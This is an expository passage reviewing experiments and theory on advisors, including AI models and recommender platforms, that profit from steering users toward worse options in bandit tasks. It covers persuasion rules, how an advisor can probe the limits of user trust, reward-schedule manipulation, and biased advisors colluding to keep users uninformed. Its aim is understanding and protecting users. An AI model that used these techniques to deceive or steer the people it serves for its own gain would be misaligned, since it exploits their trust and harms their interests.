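Bradley Doll and colleagues studied how people learn when the advice they get may be false. Doll, Jacobs and colleagues (2009), in *Instructional control of reinforcement learning*, asked people to choose between symbols that paid off with different probabilities, and falsely told them that one symbol had the highest or lowest chance of reward. People followed the instruction despite what they experienced. Doll, Hutchison and Frank (2011), in *Dopaminergic genes predict individual differences in susceptibility to confirmation bias*, gave instructions that were only sometimes wrong, and again found that people relied on them too much, which made them learn the true odds less well. That experiment had more than 70 participants, according to Brown University (2011). In a later test, those most prone to the bias tended to choose symbols the experimenters had recommended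 over symbols that were more likely to be correct.

Tardiff, Graves and Thompson-Schill (2018), in *The Role of Frontostriatal Systems in Instructed Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the experiment with 126 people and analysed the 103 who met a minimum standard on the symbols without advice. Participants saw each of three pairs of symbols 80 times and tried to pick the better symbol in each pair. The instructions falsely described the worse symbol in one pair as the best of all six. The comparison was another pair with the same odds and no advice.

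A typical participant picked the better symbol about 43% of the time in the pair with false advice and 66% of the time in the comparison pair (both converted from the paper's log-odds). Participants were still improving on the pair with false advice in the last quarter of training, so the bias might have disappeared in a longer game. The bias was still strong in a test without feedback right after training, where participants chose the recommended symbol over an equally poor one about 83% of the time. They had little reason to try harder, since everyone received $20 regardless of performance.

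Participants varied widely around these averages. Seven people with a particular combination of two gene variants chose the recommended symbol over the equally good one every time in the test. They were also the only genetic group to show no sign of learning to reject the advice during training. Seven people are too few to draw firm conclusions about the genetics, but an advisor may still gain a lot from a few users even when it gains little on average.

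The studies reach different conclusions about how false advice works. Both of Doll's studies favour a confirmation bias, in which players learn more from results that agree with the instruction and less from those that contradict it. Tardiff and colleagues got the best fit from a model in which players learn the true values but add a fixed amount to the recommended symbol's value when they choose. The table applies these ideas to the running example, with new calculations of the long-run value a user would attach to arm 2 when choosing. The value for arm 1 is 0.6.

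| How advice affects the user | Arm 2 pays 50% of the time | Arm 2 pays 30% of the time | Arm 2 never pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises only the starting estimate | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Adds an outcome bonus of 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Makes a success count twice as much as a failure | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0 |
| Adds 0.2 at the moment of choice | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Confirmation bias only works on an arm that sometimes succeeds, so it can't keep a user choosing one that never does. The outcome bonus and the bias at the moment of choice have the same long-run effect as long as the user trusts the recommendation, but their effects differ if the user stops trusting it. A user who was biased only when choosing already knows that arm 2 is worse and can switch to arm 1 immediately, while one who learned from inflated rewards first has to unlearn the value they gave arm 2.

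### A suggestion in every round

In most bandit models with an advisor, the advisor makes a new recommendation each round. In *Human-AI Learning Performance in Multi-Armed Bandits*, Pandya, Huang and colleagues (2018) tested this setup with 52 online workers, who played games with six slot machines and 30 pulls. In each round, the player named a machine, saw which one an algorithm suggested, and then made a final choice. Everyone played once alone and once with each of four algorithms, in varying order. The algorithms saw the same results as the player and could only make suggestions.

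Two of the algorithms were epsilon-greedy, one picking at random 10% of the time and the other 90% of the time. The third was UCB, and the fourth was a version of UCB that gradually reduces its exploration bonus to zero by the last pull, which suits a short game. Playing alone, people had an average regret of 23, the same as UCB. The modified UCB had a regret of 22, and the two epsilon-greedy algorithms had 36 and 40.

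Players immediately switched to the algorithm's suggestion in only about 4% of rounds, or roughly once per game, perhaps because naming a machine first made them reluctant to change their minds. But the suggestions did affect their later choices. When playing alone, people took an average of 5.4 pulls to choose a machine that the modified UCB would have suggested, compared with fewer than two when they could see its suggestions. A platform would therefore have missed most of its influence if it had counted only immediate switches instead of measuring the share of rounds in which players chose the target arm.

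Algorithms that performed better on their own did not always make better advisors. With the modified UCB, players did better than either they or the algorithm did alone. Their regret was on average 6 points lower than with ordinary UCB, although the two algorithms differed by only 1 point on their own. On its own, the mostly greedy algorithm did 13 points worse than UCB, but players did about as well with it as with UCB. Chan and colleagues similarly found in simulations that a person who learns better alone isn't always easier for a robot to help.

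This may be partly because people follow advice more readily when it resembles their own way of exploring. Pandya and colleagues sorted the players by hand into 21 who explored widely and then settled on one or two machines, and 31 who kept exploring at about the same rate. In the first group, 57% had their best game with the modified UCB, which explores in a similar way. In the second, 16% did, while 39% had their best game with the mostly greedy algorithm. The groups are small and the researchers defined them after seeing the data, so the pattern needs a separate test. If it holds, an advisor could gain influence by imitating how a user explores.

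Players could also tell good advisors from poor ones. They gave the modified UCB an average trust rating of 4.8 and the mostly random algorithm 2.5. But random suggestions are easier to recognise than those of an advisor that is usually helpful and occasionally recommends the option it prefers.

### Steering people with rewards alone

Some researchers have tried to steer people without giving any advice, by controlling when rewards appear. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) announced a competition to do this. A player chooses 100 times between two options and sees only whether the chosen option gave a reward. The designer tries to get the player to choose a target option as often as possible. The designer must assign exactly 25 rewards to each option but can decide in which rounds to place them, either in advance or in response to the player's choices.

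The competition aimed to test whether reward schedules based on mathematical models of learning steer people better than schedules based on rules of thumb from psychology. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, a schedule fitted to the right model led a simulated learner to the target 64% of the time, or 70% if the schedule could adapt. Putting the target's rewards first and the other option's last achieved 55%. Schedules fitted to the wrong model achieved 53% and 52%, so the advantage depends on knowing how the learner learns.

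The organisers then tested the entries on 3,521 people. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025) describe the winning algorithm in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*. They based it on the psychological idea that people value regularity for its own sake, not on a fitted model of learning. The algorithm rewards the target in a predictable rhythm, at first in quick succession and then at longer intervals of up to four choices. If the player tries the other option, the rhythm stops until the player commits to the target again. The algorithm places many of the other option's rewards in rounds when the player is likely to choose the target and so miss them, and it leaves the rest until the end.

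The 262 people who played against this algorithm chose the target 69.8% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they had no preference. The standardised effect size was large, at 1.16. People who split their choices fairly evenly found about 28 rewards. The others found about 24.6, slightly fewer than the 25 expected from random choice.

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues argue that models based only on learning from rewards may be incomplete. However, their experiment doesn't fully separate a preference for patterns from ordinary learning. Because the algorithm hid rewards on the other option, players found fewer rewards per choice there, so even a learner indifferent to patterns would have learned to avoid it.

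The result shows how much a designer can steer people's choices even when it must give both options the same number of rewards. It provides little evidence about advice, since the designers fully controlled the timing of rewards and never recommended anything. They were more like an attacker who alters the feedback a bandit algorithm receives.

### Advisors with something to gain

The theory centres on an advisor who makes recommendations every round and profits when the user pulls the wrong arm, but experiments have tested this case least. Biele and colleagues' advisors earned more when the player did. In Tardiff and colleagues' experiment, the false advice came from the task instructions, which participants had no obvious reason to distrust. Pandya and colleagues' algorithms had no payoffs of their own.

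People may respond differently to an advisor they can judge repeatedly. Biele and colleagues cite earlier brain research in which players tracked the quality of the advice they received on every trial of a strategic game. *Neural arbitration between social and individual learning systems* uses a model in which a player estimates how accurate the current advice is, how inclined the advisor is to help, and how changeable the advisor's intentions are. Such a player would eventually discount a crudely self-serving advisor, but would find it harder to detect one who was honest at first and exploited the player's trust later.

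These experiments also can't show whether disclosing a conflict of interest helps. Knowing about the expert's bias made participants in Chung and Harbaugh's experiment more sceptical, but that experiment tested persuasion, not learning from repeated rewards. In a bandit game, the effect of disclosure would depend on whether it changes the user's initial expectation or the outcome bonus. In the running example with τ = 10 and an outcome bonus of 0.2, the effect of a warning that lowers only the initial expectation of arm 2 wears off, and the user still ends up pulling arm 2 in 73% of rounds. A warning that cuts the bonus to 0.05 lowers this to 38%, compared with 27% for a user who never heard the recommendation. To tell these effects apart, an experiment would have to warn only some players and run long enough for first impressions to fade.

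## What limits the advisor: ignorance, competition and a user who plans ahead

In the running example, the advisor's best rule recommends arm 2 two-thirds of the time when arm 1 is good, and the advisor loses all its influence if it does so even slightly more often. To find that limit, it has to know the user's prior belief about arm 1 and what arm 2 is worth to them. Most results on persuasion assume that the advisor knows both. They also usually assume that it is the only advisor and that the user considers only the current round.

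### Learning how far a user will go

An advisor without this knowledge can learn it from users' choices. Suppose the user in each round knows that round's rule and responds optimally. The advisor announces that it will recommend arm 2 half of the time when arm 1 is good, and waits until it has to recommend arm 2. The user follows the recommendation, so the advisor tries 3/4, which the user rejects, then 5/8, which the user accepts, and so on. Ten such tests locate the limit of 2/3 to within a thousandth.

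Bacchiocchi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2024), in *Online Bayesian Persuasion Without a Clue*, extend this idea to any number of arms and states, for an advisor that knows neither the prior nor the user's payoffs. They describe each message by the probability of sending it in each state, because the user's response depends on nothing else about the rule. In the running example, the user follows "arm 2" as long as

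0.3 × P("arm 2" when arm 1 is good) ≤ 0.2 × P("arm 2" when arm 1 is bad)

The 0.3 is the prior chance that arm 1 is good (0.6) times the user's loss from pulling arm 2 in that case (0.5), and the 0.2 is the prior chance that arm 1 is bad (0.4) times their gain from pulling arm 2 in that case (0.5). The advisor needs only the ratio of these two products. Estimating the prior and the payoffs separately would work badly, because a small error could put the advisor on the wrong side of the limit.

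The advisor's regret is how much less total payoff it gets than if it had used the best rule in every round. With Bacchiocchi and colleagues' algorithm, regret over T rounds grows like √T, which is about 1,000 for a million rounds, ignoring constants. Those constants include a factor that is 6 for two states and two arms but 184,756 for ten of each, and Bacchiocchi and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this kind of exponential growth in the worst case. The advisor's ignorance therefore protects users little in simple choices and possibly a lot in complicated ones.

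Users may also differ from round to round. Bernasconi, Celli and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Online Bayesian Persuasion*, let an adversary choose each user's type from a finite list. The advisor knows the prior and every type's payoffs, but not which type it is facing, and it sees only which arm the user pulls. Over T rounds, its regret against the best fixed rule still grows only like √T, while the best earlier bound was T^(4/5). The improvement comes from treating each rule as a list of payoffs, one for each type, so the advisor has to learn only about as many quantities as there are types, even though there are infinitely many rules. The computation in each round can take exponentially long, unless the advisor offers a menu of rules and lets users reveal their type by picking one.

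An advisor with a single attempt can't learn. Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2021), in *Regret-Minimizing Bayesian Persuasion*, consider a user who adopts or rejects a proposal. If the advisor knows nothing about the user's payoffs, no rule does well against every possible user. If it knows only which states make adoption more attractive to the user, it can keep its loss to at most 1/e, about 0.37, however many states there are.

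### A user with a second source

Many users have information besides the advisor's message. Suppose the user in the running example also sees a review that is right 80% of the time about whether arm 1 is about to pay. The figures for this case are a new calculation. Without the advisor, the user pulls arm 2 after a bad review, which happens in 44% of rounds, and earns 0.7 per round on average. An advisor that knows how accurate the review is, but not whether it is good or bad, can raise arm 2's share of pulls only to 55%. It does this by sending, in a third of rounds, a message against arm 1 strong enough that the user pulls arm 2 even after a good review. Its other message leaves the user just willing to pull arm 2 after a bad review. The advisor therefore adds 11 percentage points to arm 2's share, compared with 80 when the user has no other source.

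*Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) studies an advisor that doesn't know how accurate the other source is. The advisor varies how favourable its messages are to arm 1 and watches for sudden changes in behaviour. In the example, when arm 1 is good, everyone pulls arm 2 if the message alone would leave the user's belief in arm 1 below 0.2. Between 0.2 and 0.8, only the 20% of users with a bad review pull arm 2, and above 0.8 nobody does. The beliefs at which the share pulling arm 2 drops show how strongly each review sways users, and the sizes of the drops show how often each review appears.

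The advisor's regret over T rounds grows like T^(3/4), which is about 32,000 for a million rounds, ignoring constants. Vurankaya and Topcu assume two arms, an advisor that knows the prior and everyone's payoffs, and a user who combines both sources by Bayes' rule. The advisor also has to see the state. They cite a 2026 result that in a related class of games, a player who sees only the other side's actions generally can't learn to do well.

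The user's protection comes mainly from the review itself, which removes most of the advisor's influence from the start. Hiding the review's accuracy from the advisor adds a loss of about 3% per round at a million rounds, and this share shrinks as the game goes on.

### Why obedient users are hard to learn from

An advisor learns little from users who always do as it recommends. Komiyama and Noda (2021), in *Deviation-Based Learning*, show this for a well-meaning navigation app used by local drivers. The value of taking a certain road, compared with the alternative, is

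xθ + z

The app and the drivers both have x, the details of the trip. Only the drivers know θ, a lasting feature of the road such as how dangerous it is, and only the app has data on z, the day's traffic. The app records whether drivers take its advice, but never how a trip went.

Suppose x = 1 and θ = 0.5, and the app knows only that θ is between 0 and 0.6, so it uses 0.3. Traffic is z = −0.4. The app estimates the road's value at −0.1 and recommends the alternative, although the road is really worth 0.1. The driver infers from this that z is below −0.3. In Komiyama and Noda's model z follows a standard normal distribution, so such values average about −1. The driver therefore estimates the road's value at −0.5 and follows the recommendation. The app learns nothing about θ, because any driver who knew θ to be below 1 would have done the same.

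Now suppose the app says the two routes are about equal whenever its estimate is between −0.2 and 0.2. The driver then knows that z is between −0.5 and −0.1, about −0.3 on average, and correctly takes the road. The app learns that θ is above 0.3, which halves its range of uncertainty.

With only two messages, the app's estimate of θ soon becomes good enough that almost nobody deviates. The estimate then stops improving, so drivers' total regret grows almost in proportion to T. With the third message, total regret stays below a constant however many drivers there are, and in one of Komiyama and Noda's simulations it was 99% lower than with two. Naming an arm is enough only when the advisor has nothing left to learn from users' choices.

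Similarly, if users always follow a self-serving advisor that recommends arm 2 in 50% of good rounds, the advisor can't tell whether they would also follow at 60%. To find out, it has to risk a refusal, and it loses a pull each time a user refuses.

### Several advisors with different biases

A user who doesn't trust one advisor can consult others. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, ask when several biased advisors can serve a user as well as one that fully shares the user's interests. Their advisors are AI models. In one example, a doctor consults medical models sponsored by rival drug companies.

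Their main condition uses the convex hull of the advisors' payoffs. The convex hull of a set of points contains every weighted average of them, with weights that add up to 1 and are never negative. For two points it is the line segment between them, and for three it is a triangle. Here, a point is the complete list of one player's payoffs, for every option in every state. The user's payoffs u lie within ε of the hull if some weights w_i and a constant c satisfy

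| Σ_i w_i · U_i(a, y) + c − u(a, y) | ≤ ε

for every option a and state y, where U_i is advisor i's payoff. The constant is harmless because adding the same amount to all of a player's payoffs doesn't change what they prefer.

Suppose the running example has two advisors, and both see whether arm 1 is good. Each cares about the user's reward, but advisor 1 also earns a commission of 0.6 when the user pulls arm 1, and advisor 2 earns 0.6 when the user pulls arm 2. Whichever arm the user pulls, the average of the two advisors' payoffs is the user's reward plus 0.3. So the user's payoffs lie in the hull, and ε is 0.

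| What the user learns | Arm 2's share | User | Advisor 1 | Advisor 2 | Average of the advisors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0.6 | 1.20 | 0.60 | 0.9 |
| What advisor 2's best rule reveals | 80% | 0.6 | 0.72 | 1.08 | 0.9 |
| Whether arm 1 is good | 40% | 0.8 | 1.16 | 1.04 | 1.1 |

Neither advisor alone would help the user much. Advisor 1 would say nothing, since the user pulls arm 1 anyway, and advisor 2 would use the 80% rule. Neither outcome can last when both advisors are present, because advisor 2 gains by telling the truth if the user learns nothing, and advisor 1 gains by telling the truth if advisor 2 uses the 80% rule.

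The general proof works the same way. Suppose the user does worse than with a perfectly aligned advisor. If any advisor switched to the rule that is best for the user, the user's payoff would rise, and so would the weighted average of the advisors' payoffs. At least one advisor would therefore gain by switching. In a Nash equilibrium nobody gains by changing only their own rule, so the user can't do worse in equilibrium. When the condition holds only approximately, the user may fall short by up to 2ε.

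The commissions don't have to be equal. If advisor 1 earned 0.6 and advisor 2 earned 0.2, weights of 1/4 and 3/4 would make the commissions cancel. The user doesn't need to know the weights, which appear only in the proof.

The result depends on strong assumptions about the players. The advisors must fix their rules in advance and at the same time, and reach an equilibrium, which may be very hard to compute. The user must know the rules and either respond optimally or make only small mistakes of a particular kind. When the user consults every advisor, the proof also assumes that an aligned advisor can convey the user's best option, or at least roughly what each option is worth. Collina and colleagues can drop this assumption if the user evaluates all the advisors beforehand and then relies only on the best one.

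The advisors must also take each other into account. Collina and colleagues give an example with a judge, a prosecutor and a defence attorney, in which two thirds of defendants are guilty. The judge gets 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one, and the two lawyers' payoffs add up to the judge's. If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor reveals nothing, because the judge would convict anyway, and the defence attorney makes half of the guilty defendants look the same as the innocent ones. The judge then averages 5/3 instead of 2.

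### Evidence on the convex hull

Collina and colleagues tested whether combinations of biased models come closer to a person's values than single models do. In one test, a language model scored 1,000 moral scenarios. Its scores under one prompt stood in for the user's values, and its scores under 100 rewordings of that prompt stood in for the advisors'. In another test, average human ratings of films stood in for the user's values. The best weighted average of all 100 advisors had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single advisor's for the moral scenarios and 71% lower for the films. An equal-weight average did worse than the best single advisor on films, so the choice of weights matters. Combinations of nine language models also matched individual people's answers to opinion surveys better than any single model did.

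These tests are encouraging but don't show that the theorem's condition holds. They measure average error, which can still be large after being halved, while the theorem in its basic form requires a limit on the error for every option in every state.

A separate set of simulations computed equilibria for small games with up to six advisors. The user always earned at least what the theorem guarantees, and often more. Adding a second advisor usually raised the user's payoff significantly. According to the conference abstract of *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, competition doesn't always help when the convex-hull condition fails.

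### Shared biases and side deals

The condition fails when the advisors have the same bias. If both advisors in the example earned 0.6 from arm 2, every weighted average would include that commission. The smallest possible ε would be 0.3, so the theorem would guarantee the user only 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2, which is less than they get by ignoring both advisors. In one equilibrium, one advisor would use the 80% rule and the other would say nothing.

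Adding advisors helps only if their biases differ, because a mistake they all share remains however many there are. Collina and colleagues consider advisors whose payoffs are random and independent but equal the user's on average, as when many developers try to build an aligned model and each makes different mistakes. With two options and two states, their formula implies that about 254 such advisors are enough to reduce ε to 0.1 with 95% probability.

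Nash equilibrium also rules out only gains from one advisor changing its rule alone, so advisors might still gain by colluding. The following argument is new. If the user's payoffs lie exactly in the hull and every weight is positive, the user's payoff is a weighted average of the advisors' payoffs, so any agreement that benefits all the advisors also benefits the user. Advisors therefore can't all gain by agreeing to keep the user ignorant unless some of them compensate the others.

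Advisors can sometimes agree to stay silent if one compensates the other. Suppose advisor 1's commission is 2 and advisor 2's is still 0.6. The user's payoffs are still in the hull, so every equilibrium gives the user 0.8. If both advisors stay silent, advisor 1's payoff rises from 2.0 to 2.6, while advisor 2's falls from 1.04 to 0.6. Advisor 1 can then pay 0.5 per round for advisor 2's silence, which leaves both advisors better off and returns the user's payoff to 0.6. The advisors could also trade favours in other markets instead of using a payment.

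### One rule for everyone or one for each user

In *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026), Collina, Goel and colleagues extend the model to many users with different interests. They find that competition protects users better when advisors can use a different rule for each user.

In one example, two users need the same piece of information, and two advisors have it. Advisor 1 gains 1/3 if user 1 gets the answer right and 2/3 if user 2 gives up without trying. Advisor 2 has the same payoffs with the users swapped. With a single public rule, whatever helps one user also helps the other. If both advisors stay silent, both users give up and each advisor gets 2/3. An advisor that revealed the answer would get only 1/3, so silence is an equilibrium and the users learn nothing. With personal rules, each advisor can inform only the user it wants to succeed, so both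 users get the answer.

Personal messages can help users when advisors compete, but they let a single advisor exploit each user separately. Competing advisors can also serve everyone with a public rule, but only under stricter conditions, for instance if each advisor's payoff is a weighted sum of the users' payoffs and the advisor can reveal everything it knows. In Collina and colleagues' survey data, this stricter match between models and people had errors roughly 40% larger than the weaker match that is enough with personal rules.

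The follow-up also covers advisors who know different things. In that case, it guarantees users only what an aligned advisor could offer using information that all the relevant advisors have. This guarantee may be very weak if one advisor knows far more than its rivals.

### Platforms that learn from their users

Such gaps arise easily when advisors get their information from users. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2022) studies two platforms that each commit to a bandit algorithm. Users then choose a platform and stay with it. Each platform's payoff rises with its number of users and doesn't depend on which arms they pull.

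With a single user, competition forces the platforms to offer the best algorithm. With many users and separate data, an equilibrium can give users anything between what the best algorithm achieves with everyone's data and what it achieves with one user's data. A platform that already has everyone's data can keep its users with a poor algorithm, because a user who switched alone would join a rival that could learn only from that user.

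By a rough calculation, a lone user who runs Thompson sampling on the running example for 100 rounds plays arm 2 in about a third of them, because the arms' odds, 0.6 and 0.5, are hard to tell apart. A platform that favors arm 2 and has learned the odds from thousands of users could therefore send each user to that arm in almost a third of rounds without giving any of them a reason to leave.

Sharing data between the platforms removes this advantage, but users then prefer a platform that explores little and relies on what the other platform's users find out. Platforms therefore explore less than would be best for everyone. Jagadeesan and colleagues construct cases in which this makes every symmetric equilibrium fall short of the best outcome.

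The two lines of work differ mainly in what a rival can offer. In the proof by Collina and colleagues, any advisor can switch to the rule that is best for the user, but in the market that Jagadeesan and colleagues study, a new platform lacks the data to do this. Competition therefore probably protects users better where information is widely available, as with published drug trials, than where one platform has collected most of it.

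### A user who plans ahead

A user can also influence the advisor by refusing what it offers. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) studies an algorithm that recommends one item at a time to maximise the time users spend. Users decide deliberately whether to start on an item, but impulse determines how long they continue. For example, someone may want calm music while working but get absorbed in songs by a favourite singer. If they play those songs whenever the algorithm offers them, it cannot increase their listening time by offering calm music instead.

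The same reasoning applies when the advisor offers one arm per round and the user can accept or refuse it. Suppose that, as before, arm 1 is worth 0.6 to the user and arm 2 is worth 0.5, but the advisor earns 1/3 when the user pulls arm 1 and 1 when the user pulls arm 2. Other users prefer arm 2, so the advisor starts by offering it. A user who refuses gets nothing that round but shows that they don't prefer arm 2, and the advisor offers arm 1 from then on.

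Whether refusing is worthwhile depends on how much the user cares about the future. Let γ be the weight they give to a reward one round later, so that a reward two rounds later has weight γ², and so on. Accepting arm 2 forever is worth 0.5 / (1 − γ), and refusing once is worth 0.6γ / (1 − γ). Refusing is better if γ is above 0.5 / 0.6. Shirali expresses this in terms of the user's effective horizon, 1 / (1 − γ), which is roughly the number of rounds they take into account. The user should refuse if

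1 / (1 − γ) > r₁ / (r₁ − r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the user's rewards from arms 1 and 2. The right-hand side is the critical horizon, which is six rounds in the example. A user who looks further ahead than that gives up 0.6 once and then gets their preferred arm. One who doesn't accepts arm 2 every time and loses 0.1 per round, or 100 over 1,000 rounds. In Shirali's terms, the first user aligns the algorithm with their interests, and the algorithm aligns the second with its own.

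The critical horizon matters only if users with other tastes weigh heavily enough in the advisor's expected payoff to determine its opening move. Suppose the users who prefer arm 2 would refuse arm 1. The advisor then loses 1 if it opens with arm 1 and the user refuses, and 1/3 if it opens with arm 2 and the user refuses. If it knows that more than three quarters of users refuse arm 2, it opens with arm 1, and those users get what they want without giving anything up.

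### How a small signal helps

Refusing an arm costs the user a whole round's reward. Shirali shows that a button for expressing dislike can make this cheaper, even if pressing it has a small cost c. The user presses the button when the advisor offers arm 2 but still accepts the arm some of the time. They have to accept it less often than ρ, the advisor's payoff from arm 1 divided by its payoff from arm 2, or arm 2 would remain the more profitable offer. The critical horizon becomes

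(r₁ − ρ · r₂ + c) / (r₁ − r₂)

The table applies this formula to the example with c = 0.01. Horizons are in rounds.

| User's reward from arm 2 | Loss per round from arm 2 | Critical horizon without the button | With the button, ρ = 1/3 | With the button, ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 2 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | 6 | 4.4 | 1.6 |
| 0.59 | 0.01 | 60 | 41 | 7.9 |

The button helps most when the advisor earns almost as much from arm 1 as from arm 2. The table also shows that users need the most foresight when the arms are nearly equal, which is when they have the least to lose in each round.

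Shirali's model assumes that users know their own rewards and that the algorithm has an accurate model of how each type of user behaves. It also treats all users of one type as a single player. If only one of them started refusing, the algorithm might not interpret the refusal correctly. Shirali does cite earlier studies that found evidence that users choose what to engage with to shape later recommendations.

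Refusing arm 2 gives the user no leverage if the advisor earns nothing from arm 1, as in the original running example, because the advisor loses nothing by offering arm 2 again after every refusal. If such an advisor controls which arms the user can pull, planning ahead doesn't help the user.

When the advisor can only give advice, a user who plans ahead may still gain from the advisor's ignorance. Suppose the advisor is testing how often it can recommend arm 2 when arm 1 is good, and the same user returns every round. The user would be willing to follow the advice at any rate up to 2/3 but refuses whenever the rate is above 1/3. The advisor's tests then settle near 1/3, and the user earns 0.7 per round instead of 0.6. By a new calculation, the user loses less than 1 in total by refusing during ten tests and gains about 100 over 1,000 rounds from the better advice. The advisor's regret guarantees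 don't cover this case because they assume that users respond to each round on its own.
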